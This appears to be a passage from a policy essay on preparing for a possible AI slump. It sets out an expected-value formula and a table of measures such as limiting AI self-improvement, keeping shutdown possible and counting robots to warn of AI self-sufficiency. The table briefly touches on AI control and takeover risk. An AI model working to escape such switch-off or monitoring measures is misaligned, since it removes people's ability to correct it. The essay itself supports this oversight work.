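Spending was still rising in late 2026, so an AI winter in the next few years seems unlikely. Preparation can still be worthwhile if it is cheap. It pays when

q × B > c

where q is the chance of a winter, B is what the preparation would be worth if one came, and c is its cost. Suppose that five specialists spend a year drafting laws for a slump, at a cost of $1.5 million, and that the chance of a winter is 5%. The work pays for itself if having the drafts ready would be worth more than $30 million in a winter. For comparison, Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterm elections.

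Most of these preparations would be useful even without a winter, which is a better reason to make them than the seemingly overwhelming number of lives they might save. If a severe winter has a 5% chance of happening, the drafts raise the chance that people use it well by one percentage point, and using it well raises humanity's chance of survival by two percentage points, the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02, or one in 100,000. For eight billion people, that is 80,000 lives. But nobody knows whether the drafts would raise the chance of good use by one point or zero, and multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous loss can justify almost any expense.

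A limit on AI that improves AI would also be useful in a winter, since it would stop companies from using AI to replace the researchers they laid off. Keeping reserves outside AI shares would not help in every case, but it works like insurance, and a funder can choose how much to set aside. The judgements in the table are inferences from the evidence on funding, robots and alignment.

| Action | No winter | Winter with slow robotics | Winter with fast robotics | Helps in all three? |
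|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft laws and build coalitions | Congress could use them in 2027 | Campaigners can use a brief opening | The same, if the laws also cover robots | Yes |
| Give outside evaluators a legal right of access | They can check companies that are moving fast | They can keep working when companies are short of cash | They can also check robot software | Yes |
| Base warnings on tested capabilities | Politicians have facts to go on, as well as forecasts | The warnings survive a crash | The warnings survive a crash | Yes |
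| Limit how fast AI improves AI | Slows the most dangerous research | Keeps AI from cancelling the delay | Keeps AI from cancelling the delay | Yes |
| Secure infrastructure and practise running it by hand | Limits damage from attacks | Protects against models already in use | Makes it easier to switch machines off | Yes |
| Count robots and the workers AI needs | Warns that AI is becoming self-sufficient | Confirms that people still have time | Gives the most important warning | Yes |
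| Hold reserves outside AI shares | Loses some profit | Keeps safety groups open | Keeps safety groups open | No |
| Require people in power, chips and robot repair | Helps only if robots spread quickly | Costs money for little gain | Helps most | No |
| Speed up job losses to provoke a ban | Might work, but harms many people | Probably fails, because AI takes fewer jobs | Makes AI less dependent on people | No |
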